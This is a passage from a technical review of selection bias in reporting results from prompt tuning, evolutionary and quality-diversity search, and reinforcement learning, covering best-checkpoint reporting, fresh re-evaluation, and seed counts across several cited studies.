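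Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using random search and the prompt-optimisation tool DSPy at four budgets, which gave 176 combinations of subject, tool, model and budget. They first compared every method with the expected score of SIREN's weighted choice. The top score on the pool was off by 1.85 percentage points on average, and SIREN by 0.24. But someone who reports the top score intends to use the top prompt, so most of that difference arises because the two numbers measure different things. When the team compared each method with its own target, the average errors were 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 for SIREN. With either method, the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt was correct in 165 of the 176 cases.

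The second comparison doesn't show that the top score can be trusted, either. It treats each prompt's accuracy on the available questions as its true accuracy, so it doesn't account for luck in which questions were in the pool.

The paper's simulations, where the true accuracies are known, provide clearer evidence of selection bias. With 500 items and equally good candidates, the top score was too high by 1.5 points with three candidates and by 4.0 with fifty, while SIREN stayed within 0.3 points. In a similar simulation with fifty candidates, the ordinary 95 per cent interval around the top score covered the truth 49.3 per cent of the time, and SIREN's interval 94.4 per cent. (The ordinary interval does better here than the 28 per cent calculated above because all candidates answer the same items and so share part of their error.)

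The guarantee for SIREN's interval requires smooth selection, meaning that a small change in the scores changes the weights only slightly. Picking the single top scorer doesn't meet this condition, because a tiny change in the scores can switch the winner. When two candidates were close but not equal, interval coverage under top-scorer selection fell to 89.8 per cent. With smooth weights, coverage stayed between 93.7 and 96.0 per cent.

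The guarantee also applies only to the shortlist from one completed search. To see how much a new search might differ, Zhang and colleagues repeated one tuning procedure ten times, using five samples of development items with two seeds each. The weighted choice from the original shortlist scored 0.47 points lower than the single prompts that the repeated searches returned. The 95 per cent interval for this difference ran from −2.98 to 1.89 points, which is too wide to show that one score can be used in place of the other.

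### What each correction costs

For a typical search in the population of 100, in which the winner scores 11.2 and the runner-up 9.6, the corrections compare as follows:

| Method | Extra evaluations | Estimate of the winner's true fitness | 95% interval | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 11.2 | 3.4 to 19.0 | the score played no part in the choice |
| Shrinkage | 0 | 2.2 | −1.3 to 5.7 | the prior is right |
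| Conditional interval | 0 | 5.4 | −26 to 18 | normal noise with known σ |
| Interval wide enough for all 100 | 0 | 11.2 | −2.7 to 25.1 | normal noise with known σ |
| Fresh evaluation | 16 | 2.2 on average | about ±2 | the new draws are independent of the search |

With the right prior, shrinkage is as accurate here as the mean of five fresh evaluations. In general, when each individual has been evaluated once, shrinkage with the right prior is as accurate as the mean of (s² + σ²)/s² fresh evaluations. If s is wrongly assumed to be 4, shrinkage is barely more accurate than a single fresh evaluation, and its error usually makes the individual look better than it is. Someone who can run only a few fresh evaluations can combine them with the shrunken score. Averaging that score equally with the mean of five fresh evaluations reduces the typical error from 1.8 to 1.3. The combined figure still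 depends on the prior, so a report should give the fresh average separately.

Another option is to reuse the existing evaluations. Cross-fitting divides each individual's evaluations into two halves, picks a winner on one half, records its score on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. Bootstrap correction repeatedly resamples the scores to estimate how much selection inflates the top score, then subtracts that amount.

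*Valuing Winners* compared such methods in simulated experiments, mostly with two options. For estimating the winner's own mean, cross-fitting had the least bias when the options differed by at most half a standard deviation of a single observation. At 0.8 standard deviations, it was better not to correct. Corrections also make an estimate more variable, so a company may no longer be able to tell whether the winner beats its current product. The paper found the hybrid intervals of Andrews and colleagues stable but wider than necessary. The best way to choose an option, as opposed to estimating its value, was to pick the one with the highest average across all the data.

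SIREN still needs fresh data for its evaluation pool. Its main experiments used more than 1,100 questions in each subject and scored six or ten candidates on all of them. If the search has already selected one prompt, scoring only that prompt on the same questions takes a sixth or a tenth as many model calls and gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. SIREN's extra model calls make more sense when the fresh questions are also needed to help choose between the candidates.

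## How should evolutionary runs be scored so that algorithms can be compared?

Suppose two algorithms have 1,000 evaluations each, and all the individuals they try are equally good. The first scores 1,000 individuals once each, and its best recorded score is on average 3.2σ above the true fitness, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single evaluation. The second scores 100 individuals ten times each. Averaging reduces the noise to 0.32σ, so its best recorded score is on average only about 0.8σ too high. Comparing the best recorded scores would therefore make the first algorithm look far better, even though both found equally good individuals.

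If the individuals differ, recorded bests can even put the worse algorithm first. With s = 2 and σ = 4, the normal model gives:

| Algorithm | Winner's recorded score | Winner's true fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 individuals, one evaluation each | 14.5 | 2.9 |
| 100 individuals, ten evaluations each | 5.9 | 4.2 |

Plots of the highest score so far in a run have the same problem. If all individuals are equally good and each is evaluated once, the curve still rises from 1.5σ after ten evaluations to 2.5σ after 100 and 3.2σ after 1,000.

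Researchers who use artificial problems can avoid this error because they know every individual's true fitness. But they can still overrate an algorithm by crediting it with a good solution that it tried but didn't keep.

### Visiting the best solution without returning it

In *Evaluating Noisy Optimisation Algorithms*, Lucas, Liu and Pérez-Liébana measured how much this matters on two problems. A solution to either problem is a string of ten bits, so each has 1,024 possible solutions.

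- In noisy OneMax, the score is the number of ones plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.
- Noisy PMax imitates the tuning of a game player. The string is read as a binary number from 0 to 1,023, and dividing by 1,023 gives the true win rate. Each evaluation is one game, scored as 1 or 0.

They tested the (1+1) EA, which here flips each bit with probability 1/10, and a hill climber, which differs only in flipping exactly one random bit. Both algorithms score the parent and the offspring r times in every iteration and compare the averages. A budget of 500 evaluations therefore allows 250 iterations for r = 1 but only 35 for r = 7. They tried values of r from 1 to 50 and repeated each experiment 10,000 times.

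They counted successes under two rules. Under the first, a run stops and counts as a success as soon as the algorithm visits the best string. Under the second, the algorithm uses its whole budget, and the run counts as a success only if the algorithm returns the best string. The table gives the highest success rate under each rule and the value of r that produced it.

| Problem | Algorithm | Visited the best string | Returned the best string |
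|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | Hill climber | 97.4% (r = 1) | 65.4% (r = 7) |
| OneMax | (1+1) EA | 85.6% (r = 1) | 39.0% (r = 5) |
| PMax | Hill climber | 28.7% (r = 1) | 1.1% (r = 14) |
| PMax | (1+1) EA | 19.6% (r = 1) | 1.0% (r = 16) |

Repeated scoring looks like a waste of evaluations under the first rule, so someone who used that rule to choose r would pick r = 1. This would do more harm than the table suggests, because each column uses its own best r. When the hill climber tries a bit in OneMax with r = 1, the noise leaves that bit at one with probability 0.76, whatever it was before. After 250 iterations the climber has almost certainly tried every bit, so it ends with the best string, ten ones, in about 0.76¹⁰ = 6 per cent of runs. With r = 7 the probability for each bit is 0.97. The same calculation, with an allowance for bits the climber hasn't tried yet, then gives 65 per cent,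 which agrees with the simulation.

PMax shows that a search can visit the best solution without learning anything about it. An algorithm that played one game with each of 500 different strings would visit the best string in 49 per cent of runs, more often than either algorithm in the table. But about half the strings would win their only game, and picking one of these at random would return the best string in only about one run in 500.

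The second rule is too strict for PMax. The second-best string wins 99.9 per cent of its games, but returning it counts as a failure. An algorithm that played all 500 games with that string would still see no loss 61 per cent of the time. A success rate of 1 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the returned strings were bad. Lucas and colleagues chose the success rate because it made the two rules easy to compare, and say that any measure of the final solution's quality would do. The average true win rate of the returned strings would be more useful to someone who wants a good player.

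The number of evaluations before an algorithm first visits the best solution is its first hitting time. Theorists use it to prove how the running time of an algorithm grows with the size of the problem. Without noise this is a sensible measure, because an algorithm that never accepts a lower score can't lose the best solution after visiting it. With noise it can, but many proofs still treat the first visit as the end of the run. (Antipov and Doerr's result for LeadingOnes asks for a little more, since the algorithm must also have scored the solution correctly.)

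First hitting time still shows how quickly an algorithm can reach good solutions, and no algorithm can return the best solution before visiting it. But the measure is a poor guide to how many times to repeat each evaluation, because much of the benefit of repetition comes after the first visit, when the algorithm has to recognise the solution and keep it. According to Lucas and colleagues, two earlier analyses used first hitting times to conclude that repeated evaluation was useless for this ten-bit OneMax problem.

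### Fixed budgets and fresh scores

A fairer comparison gives each algorithm the same number of evaluations and lets it return one individual. The researcher then estimates that individual's true fitness, using separate evaluations that the algorithm can't use, and averages the results over many runs. Every evaluation that influences the search or the choice of individual counts towards the budget, including re-evaluations of old individuals. The final evaluations don't count, because they are used only to score the result.

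In artificial problems with added noise, such as the test functions of Hansen and colleagues, the noise-free value can replace the final measurements. Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, added normal noise to three standard tasks, including the control of a simulated six-legged robot. They also ran a basic algorithm without noise, as a reference for how much the noise reduces performance. But a benchmark that stops timing a run when any visited solution passes a noise-free target has the same weakness as first hitting time.

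Most games have no noise-free score to look up. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) dealt with this by playing extra episodes (complete games). It used a simple genetic algorithm to evolve neural networks with over four million parameters to play Atari games from screen pixels.

1. Each of about 1,000 networks in a generation played one episode.
2. The ten highest scorers played 30 more episodes each, and the one with the highest average went into the next generation unchanged. These 300 episodes were nearly a quarter of the total, and the team charged them to the run's budget of one billion game frames.
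3. At the end of the run, the team took the highest-scoring of these elites from any generation and averaged its score over 200 independent episodes.
4. The reported result for each game was the median over five runs.

The 200 new episodes are necessary even though each elite had already played 30, because choosing the best elite across all generations is another selection. It favours elites whose 30 episodes went well, much as reporting the best checkpoint of a reinforcement-learning run favours checkpoints that happened to score well.

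The team also tested networks with random weights and no evolution. One scored 3,620 at the game Frostbite, while the published average for DQN, an established learning algorithm, was 797. The same network had a median score of 3,170 in 200 new test episodes, so most of its advantage was real and didn't come from picking a single lucky episode among many random networks.

This protocol measures the evolved networks well, but the comparison with other algorithms was less even. The published DQN results used 200 million frames, compared with a billion for the evolved networks, although DQN needed far more computing time. Such and colleagues also chose their algorithm's settings from 36 combinations by testing them on six games, all of which are among the 13 in the results, and scoring the networks on new episodes can't correct for that overlap. They call the comparisons preliminary. They also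 hadn't yet introduced the extra episodes for elites when they ran their other large experiment, on a simulated walking humanoid.

### Archives that keep the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search returns a collection of individuals that are good in different ways. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells, for instance by how much of the time each of a robot's feet touches the ground. It keeps the highest-scoring individual in each cell, and these individuals form the archive. Common measures include the share of cells that are full, the highest fitness in the archive, and the QD-score, which is the sum of fitness over all cells (Flageat, Allard and colleagues, 2022, *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning*).

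Noise inflates the QD-score in two ways. Each cell tends to keep a lucky individual, so an archive with 1,000 cells contains up to 1,000 winners with inflated scores. The measured behaviour can also be wrong. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that walks on four legs but is placed among the three-legged walkers because of a faulty sensor reading. It replaces the real three-legged walkers because it is faster, and the archive then appears to contain a three-legged walker when it has none.

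Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) call such archives "illusory" in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*. To correct one, researchers re-evaluate every individual in it many times and place each in an empty archive according to its typical behaviour and fitness. If several end up in the same cell, only the best stays. The researchers then calculate the QD-score from this corrected archive.

Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022), in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, corrected each algorithm's archive using 50 new evaluations of each individual, which the algorithms couldn't use. On simulated walking robots that start in random positions, every algorithm lost performance after the correction. MAP-Elites lost significantly more of its QD-score than a version that evaluates each individual ten times before admitting it. Comparing uncorrected archives would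 therefore have favoured MAP-Elites, which evaluates each individual fewer times.

The correction works better for the QD-score than for the highest fitness in the archive, because taking the maximum of the new averages introduces selection bias again. With 1,000 equally good individuals and 50 new evaluations each, that maximum is still too high by almost half of σ.

*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) increased the number of new evaluations to 512 and fixed the number of evaluations an algorithm may use per generation. With 1,024 evaluations, for example, an algorithm can create 1,024 offspring and score each once, or create 128 and score each eight times. Rescoring existing archive members also counts towards this budget.

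Two of Flageat and Cully's results would have been hard to see in the recorded scores. On a two-legged walking task, MAP-Elites did worse than a version that generates new random solutions instead of improving existing ones. They think this is because MAP-Elites keeps evaluating similar solutions until one gets a high score by luck. Scoring every offspring several times made the recorded scores more accurate, but on two of the four tasks, which used a six-legged and a four-legged robot, the corrected archives were no better than those of MAP-Elites. The extra evaluations seem to have eliminated unsteady early walkers that could have led to better ones.

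Flageat and Cully use the median of the 512 scores, which can be far from the expected score. A robot that walks well in 60 per cent of its trials and falls over in the rest still gets the median score of a robot that walks well. The median is acceptable for comparing typical trials, but it would mislead someone who has to deal with the falls.

Flageat and colleagues (2025) use the same scoring, with the true values where they are known. Their new algorithm, Extract-ME, uses a quarter of each generation's evaluations to re-evaluate members of the archive. With 1,024 evaluations per generation and ten runs per task, it did at least as well as the best of five other algorithms on every task. They then added the same mechanism to PGA-MAP-Elites, which combines evolution with reinforcement learning, using 96 of the 128 evaluations per generation for new individuals and 32 for old ones. The corrected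 QD-score rose on all three tasks without any extra evaluations. They left out Grillotti and colleagues' method, ARIA, because it is meant to run on top of another algorithm and needs about ten times as many evaluations.

Re-evaluation needs an agreed set of conditions, which is harder to find when individuals compete against each other. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) calculates its six measures of quality and diversity from a tournament between the algorithm variants being compared. All variants then face the same test, but the results depend on which variants take part.

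### Scoring programs that take hours to evaluate

Hundreds of new evaluations are out of the question when each one takes hours. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, evolved the algorithms by which agents learn from rewards. The starting points were three standard algorithms, SAC, PPO and DQN, and a language model rewrote up to five parts of their code, such as the part that encourages exploration. To score a program, the system must train new agents with it, and the results can differ greatly between training seeds. The search therefore works in three stages:

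| Stage | Training steps | Training seeds | Test episodes | Programs per run | Typical time per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50,000 | 1 | 5 | 230 | 9 minutes |
| L1 | 200,000 | 2 | 10 | about 18 | 78 minutes |
| L2 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 20 | 5 | 5 hours |

(For DQN, the last stage has 500,000 steps and 30 test episodes.) The program with the highest L2 score becomes the champion. A run takes about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 for evaluating all 230 programs at L2.

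The L2 score that selects the champion is biased upwards. If the five finalists are equally good, the best of their three-seed averages is too high by about two thirds of the standard deviation between training seeds. Li and colleagues evaluated the champions again on the nine PPO and DQN tasks. The new score was lower on seven tasks, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale where 1 is the reference maximum for the task, and higher on the other two. Without selection bias, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance of at least seven of the nine scores falling, so the count alone is weak evidence. But the direction is what the theory predicts, and the team also attributes the drop to selection bias and reports the new scores.

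It isn't clear how independent those scores are of the ones used for selection. The paper's stated protocol always trains with seeds 0, 42 and 123, both in the final stage of the search and for the reported results. If the new evaluations reused these seeds, a program that happens to do well with them would keep part of its advantage. The scores did change, so something in the training or testing varied, but training with new seeds would have been a better test.

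The paper covers 26 combinations of a task and a learning algorithm but documents re-evaluation for only some of them. Its main table labels all the evolved results as independent re-evaluations, but the appendix with the details describes re-evaluation only for the nine PPO and DQN results and eight of the 17 SAC results. The remaining SAC results are for the Ant walking task, the five robot-arm tasks and the three driving tasks. The paper's two largest improvements, by factors of 363 and 141, are both on robot-arm tasks.

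The factor of 141, for the task of picking up an object and placing it, comes from a single seed. The evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9, while the original algorithm scored 6.8, 9.8 and 3.9. The evolved program solved the task once and was no better with the other two seeds. Li and colleagues say that this result should be read as a solution that "sometimes trains". Three seeds can show that success is possible, but they give only a very rough estimate of how often it will happen.

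Three seeds are enough to detect large and consistent improvements. In 11 of the 26 combinations, the worst of the three evolved scores was better than the best of the three original ones. If the evolved and original programs were equally good, this would happen in one combination out of 20, or about once in the whole table. Selection may have helped some of the 11, but it is unlikely to explain them all. For example, evolved PPO scored between 3,838 and 4,688 on the HalfCheetah running task, and the original between 1,683 and 1,778. At the other extreme, SAC on Ant improved by 1.4 per cent, while its scores varied between seeds by more than ten times as much.

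All these results describe finished programs, so they don't show how good a program RLDiscover will find on average. Li and colleagues call the nine PPO and DQN programs "best-run champions", which suggests that they chose them from several runs. They also resumed the search for one of the SAC champions, which raised its fitness from 0.760 to 0.905.

A separate experiment comes closer to measuring that average. The team ran the full method and five reduced versions three times each on eight combinations, for 144 runs. The full method had the highest average, but it led the others by only 0.026 to 0.043, and none of the differences was statistically significant (p-values between 0.20 and 0.38). One reduced version put every program through L2, so with a similar amount of computation it could try only 13 to 43 programs instead of 230. It did better than the full method on four of the eight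 combinations, including both PPO tasks, but worse on average for SAC.

That comparison between many rough evaluations and a few accurate ones depends on how the team scored the winners. The paper reports that the team audited the winners and confirmed that their fitness could be reproduced, but not whether the reported averages come from new training runs. If the averages use the same scores that the team used to select the winners, luck inflates the result more for the version that takes the best of 13 or more L2 scores than for the full method, which takes the best of five.

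## What goes wrong when reinforcement-learning results report a maximum?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts through many episodes while a learning algorithm adjusts its policy to favour actions that led to high rewards. To test the agent, researchers save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and average its rewards over further episodes.

Researchers usually save several checkpoints in each run, train with several seeds and try several settings, such as learning rates. Reporting the best of any of these inflates the result. Suppose an algorithm returns policies with an average true fitness of 50 and a run-to-run spread of 10, and each test score has evaluation noise of 5.

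| Maximum over | Average reported score | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally good checkpoints in each run | 57.7 | lucky tests |
| Five runs with different seeds | 63.0 | lucky training runs, and some lucky tests |
| 20 equally good settings, three runs each | 62.0 | settings that happened to get good seeds |

Averaging over more runs doesn't reduce the error in the first row, because each run contributes its own lucky checkpoint. In practice, policies also get better and worse during training, so the best checkpoint may really be better than the last one.

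The best of five runs will keep most of its lead in new tests, because its policy has a true fitness of about 60. But someone who trains one agent can expect only 50. In the last row, the policies behind the winning average may also be good, but the setting isn't, because training with new seeds would again give 50 on average. With 100 settings instead of 20, the best average would be 66, so reporting the maximum favours algorithms with more settings to tune.

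### The Atari 100k case

Atari 100k is a benchmark of 26 Atari games in which an agent gets only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, to learn each game. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five published algorithms and one variant 100 times on every game. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs. Each run's score was its average over 100 episodes played after training.

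Two published algorithms, CURL and SUNRISE, had been scored by other rules. CURL's score was the highest of ten evaluations during training. For SUNRISE, the researchers tried eight settings on each game, with three runs per setting, and reported the result from the best setting for that game. Both papers used an older algorithm, DER, as a baseline, so Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by each of these rules.

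Under CURL's rule, DER scored far above the published figures for CURL. The 100 runs also strongly suggested that DER was the better algorithm when end-of-training scores were used, although the published results had put CURL ahead. Changing the scoring rule affected the scores more than switching between the two algorithms did.

To imitate SUNRISE's rule, the team gave DER a dummy setting with eight values, none of which had any effect. Any gain from picking the best value was therefore due to chance, and this gain accounted for much of SUNRISE's claimed improvement over DER. With normally distributed scores, the best of eight identical three-run averages is too high by about 0.8 standard deviations of a single run's score. Averaging over 26 games doesn't reduce this error, because the maximum is taken separately for each game.

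No public code for DER on this benchmark was available, so Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own version and changed one setting to match newer algorithms. Their version may have been better than the original, which weakens the comparison with the published figures but doesn't affect the comparison of DER with itself under different scoring rules.

CURL and SUNRISE weren't unusual. Agarwal and colleagues list the 2015 DQN paper, Agent57 and an earlier paper with Agarwal as first author among those that reported the maximum during training. Others, such as the IMPALA paper, took a maximum across runs.

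Atari scores also vary a lot when the same trained agent plays again. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained three standard algorithms with ten seeds on each of five games, then played 100 games with every trained agent. On Breakout, PPO agents' scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. Averaging 1,000 games gave a mean of 209.3 with a standard error of only 3.2, but a single game typically differed from that mean by about 100 points. If someone played one game with each of ten equally good agents and reported the best score, it would be about 150 points too high.

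Clary and colleagues warn that reporting a maximum also favours agents with variable scores. They recommend scoring the selected agent again and reporting the whole distribution of scores. On Q\*bert, one algorithm's scores fell into two clusters, and few games ended with a score near the mean of 2,425, which lay between them.

### Running an algorithm many times and keeping the best result

Eiben and Jelasity's defence of reporting the best of several runs also applies to reinforcement learning, since someone who needs one good policy can train ten and use the best. Birattari and Dorigo (2007) set out to refute this defence in *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*. Agarwal and colleagues reply that "run A N times and keep the best" is a different algorithm, which they call Aᴺ, and that the best of N runs is only one result from it. Measuring Aᴺ's performance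 means repeating the whole procedure, so twenty repetitions of "best of five" take 100 training runs. An algorithm compared with A⁵ should also get five times A's training steps, which it can use for five runs or one long run.

The defence is right that the better algorithm can depend on N. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, provides an example, although it comes from coding agents, which the benchmark compares with reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote control programs for nine tasks, in three separate sessions per task, and the benchmark scored each finished program on 100 episodes that the agents had never seen. Averaged over all sessions, Astra's programs succeeded 65 per cent of the time and Opus's 61 per cent. Counting only the best session for each task, Opus leads by 81 per cent to 76.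 On one task, loading cups into a dishwasher, Opus's three programs succeeded 83, 1 and 1 per cent of the time. With so much variation, three sessions are too few to establish either ranking, but the first average estimates the success rate of a single session and the second estimates that of the best of three.

*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) found a similar reversal in offline reinforcement learning, where agents learn from recorded data and trying out a policy in the real environment may be expensive. The preferable algorithm of the two, CRR and BREMEN, changed once the user could try eight policies. The paper criticises the usual reports for omitting how results depend on this number.

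Researchers can often estimate the performance of Aᴺ without a new set of runs for every N. Ivković, Jakobović and Golub (2016), in *Measuring performance of optimization algorithms in evolutionary computation*, propose reporting quantiles, the scores that given shares of runs reach. If a single run reaches some score with probability p, the chance that at least one of n runs reaches it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

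If half of all runs score 1,000 or more, four runs have a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one such score. They also note that a record-breaking solution is worth reporting as information about the problem, not about the algorithm.

The formula assumes that the user can tell which run was best. With noisy tests, they may pick the wrong one, and the winner's score is inflated either way. Suppose algorithm A's policies have an average true fitness of 50 and a run-to-run spread of 10, while algorithm B's average 55 with a spread of 2. The user tests each policy with an evaluation noise of 10 and keeps the highest-scoring of five.

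| Algorithm | Average of single runs | Best of five, recorded score | Best of five, true fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| B | 55 | 66.9 | 55.5 |

B is better for someone who trains once, and A is better for someone who trains five times. The winners' recorded scores are slightly higher for B, and they overstate the performance of both methods' winners by at least 8 points. Measuring A⁵ and B⁵ fairly requires testing the policy selected in each repetition on fresh episodes.

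### Choosing settings on some seeds and reporting on others

For settings, the usual remedy has two stages. In the guide *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Train with every setting, using a few seeds for each, and pick the setting with the highest average.
2. Train again with that setting only, using new seeds and usually many more of them.
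3. Report the average from the second stage.

This evaluates the chosen setting with new runs, so the average is unbiased. The guide calls it a reasonable place to start and much better than tuning in a single stage, but points out two drawbacks. The first-stage runs take a lot of computation, which the final average doesn't reflect. The first stage may also have picked the wrong setting. A hundred new runs then give a narrow interval around the fitness of a mediocre setting, and readers may mistake that fitness for the best the algorithm can do.

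To include this uncertainty, Patterson and colleagues suggest resampling each setting's runs with replacement, averaging them, and recording the highest average over all settings. They repeat this many times to get a mean and a spread for the tuned algorithm. As they describe it, the mean is even more inflated than the original maximum, because resampling adds noise before each new maximum, although they present the method as a way to overcome the bias. With 20 equally good settings and ten runs each, the original maximum is too high by about 0.6 of the run-to-run spread, and the resampled one by about 0.8. Scoring each repetition's winner only on runs left out of that resample would avoid the problem.

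Rerunning with new seeds also doesn't correct for unequal tuning. The guide recommends trying the same number of hyperparameter combinations for every algorithm. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter with six values, another with two hyperparameters should get six combinations in total, not six values of each. Equal numbers can still favour the researchers' own algorithm, which they know much better than the baseline and may have spent months adjusting. Patterson and colleagues advise putting extra effort into the baseline, even at the risk of giving it a small advantage. They generally recommend against reporting results for the best combination in each environment.

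### How much tuning on few runs distorts rankings

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024), a second paper by the same group, measured how often tuning leads to wrong conclusions. The group ran four algorithms on six small control tasks, with 48 or 72 settings per algorithm and 250 runs per setting, and treated these results as the truth. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing fewer runs from the data, tuning each algorithm separately for each task, and checking whether the algorithms came out in the right order. The table gives the percentage of simulated papers in which the order was wrong.

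| Runs per setting | CliffWorld | Acrobot | MountainCar | PuddleWorld | LunarLander | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 47% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 31% | 9% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 14% | 22% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Part of the reason is that runs often either succeed or fail. On Cartpole with a standard setting, DQN scored around 20 in about 70 per cent of runs and around 250 in the rest, for an average of about 89. If someone tries this setting three times, the average will be near 20 in a third of cases and above 170 in a fifth. A tuning procedure with three runs per setting will often reject a good setting or choose a lucky one. (Reporting the best of five DQN runs would give a score near 250 in 83 per cent of papers, although most runs fail.)

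The proposed benchmark instead requires one setting for all tasks. Researchers run every setting a few times on each task and put the scores on a common scale by converting each one to the share of all recorded runs that scored lower. They then pick the setting with the highest average over tasks and test it with many new runs. With three runs per task, each setting's average covers 18 runs instead of three. This method gave the correct overall order in all 10,000 simulated papers that used it. The whole procedure took 1,762 hours of computing time, compared with 2,208 for separate tuning with ten runs per setting.

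The two methods measure different things, though. Rankings on individual tasks remained unreliable with the new method, and an algorithm that needs different settings for different tasks looks much worse under it. One of the four algorithms, DeepQ, did worse than random actions on two of the six tasks because no single setting suited them all. This result is more useful to someone who can't tune the settings than to someone who can.

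Patterson and colleagues also plotted what they call the bias of each tuning method, which is how much true fitness an algorithm loses because tuning picked the wrong setting. For DQN with ten or fewer seeds, this bias was several times larger for separate tuning than for the single setting. They link it to overestimated results in the literature, but it measures the shortfall defined earlier, not the overshoot in the recorded score.

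The team also tried tuning on a few tasks and then testing on all of them, a method that researchers had proposed for Atari and that needs less computation. When they tuned on two randomly chosen tasks out of six, the ranking of the algorithms varied widely, even with 100 runs per setting. The settings that suited two tasks often failed on the others.

### What papers report in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers choose a checkpoint on the test set, while others fix the selection rule before training. *SPG* (2025), which trains language models with reinforcement learning, reports the best checkpoint for each model and calls this "a widely used evaluation protocol". It argues that the comparison is fair because every method is treated the same way, but the rule inflates the results more for methods with noisier checkpoint scores. The paper also reports a more convincing check, in which SPG still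 beat its rivals when checkpoints were picked on one half of the test set and scored on the other.

Other papers choose checkpoints without using the test set. *AIPO* (2026) trains language models to reason and picks the best of 20 checkpoints on a separate part of the training data, applying the same rule to the methods it compares against. All the methods stopped improving after about 100 to 120 of the 200 training steps, so roughly half the checkpoints were about equally good. If *AIPO* had instead picked the best of ten such checkpoints on one of its test sets, a mathematics competition with 30 problems and 16 answers to each, sampling noise alone could have raised the reported score by up to 3.5 percentage points. *PragReST* (2026) picks checkpoints using questions that the model generated, none of which appear in its test benchmarks. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*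 (2026) chose among six checkpoints using 150 development items, and fixed that choice before running the 945 test items.

BiGym 2.0 shows how much the results for robot policies depend on the rule for choosing which checkpoints to report. For most of the learning algorithms, Zhang and colleagues report the average of the last five checkpoints in each run, a rule they fixed in advance. They also calculated the result they would have got by reporting the best of about 20 checkpoints, each tested on 100 episodes.

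| Algorithm | Best checkpoint | Last five | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 74.0% | 67.9% | 6.1 |
| DP | 61.1% | 55.7% | 5.5 |
| CQN-AS | 59.0% | 50.3% | 8.7 |
| DEAS | 54.4% | 40.8% | 13.6 |

These are averages over nine tasks and three runs. The four algorithms rank in the same order under both rules, but on the task of moving one plate, ACT leads DP when the best checkpoint is used (70.0 to 67.3), and DP leads ACT when the last five are used (61.7 to 60.1). Both leads are small enough to be chance.

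Luck explains only part of the difference. On one task, closing a dishwasher, the DEAS runs peaked at 97 per cent and averaged 27 per cent at the end, a drop far too large to be test noise. Without this task, DEAS's average difference falls from 13.6 to 6.6 points, and the averages for the four algorithms range from 5.0 to 7.0. It would make sense for someone who wants to use DEAS on that dishwasher to pick a checkpoint from before the last five, but they should not report the score that led them to pick it.

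A fixed rule for choosing a checkpoint, such as always taking the last one, can discard a good policy. In one set of experiments in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), the last checkpoint gave the best result in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and test set. Picking by reward on validation data didn't reliably help either, and in one set of experiments it never gave the best result. But the experiments compared several selection methods, so each would win only a few of the 12 by chance. The counts also don't show how much worse the losing choices were.

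A product team has more reason to pick the best checkpoint than researchers do, because it will ship only one. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that both shipped models had the highest score of their run on a 19-item test. Scores ranged from 14 to 19 and fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints. A checkpoint with a true pass rate of 90 per cent would get all 19 items right about 14 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten such checkpoints would do so 77 per cent of the time. Each run had a continuous stretch of checkpoints that scored 18 or more. This suggests that the checkpoints in that stretch were good, but the test is too small to show which was best.

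The number of training runs remains small. BiGym 2.0 uses three runs for most algorithms and one per task for the strongest, a pretrained model that takes images and instructions. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports ten. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, accepts a single seed for quantities that vary little within one run, but not for claims that a change in training helped. Three runs can mislead. In the RLDiscover study, Li and colleagues scored the same evolved program at −178.6 on the MountainCar task with three training seeds and at −144.9 with ten, because two of the three runs failed but only two of the ten.

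Some reports with many "seeds" still contain only one training run per model. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, avoids selection by always using the final checkpoint, and it tests each model in 1,500 episodes on one of its benchmarks. But its three groups of seeds are sets of starting scenes, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ.

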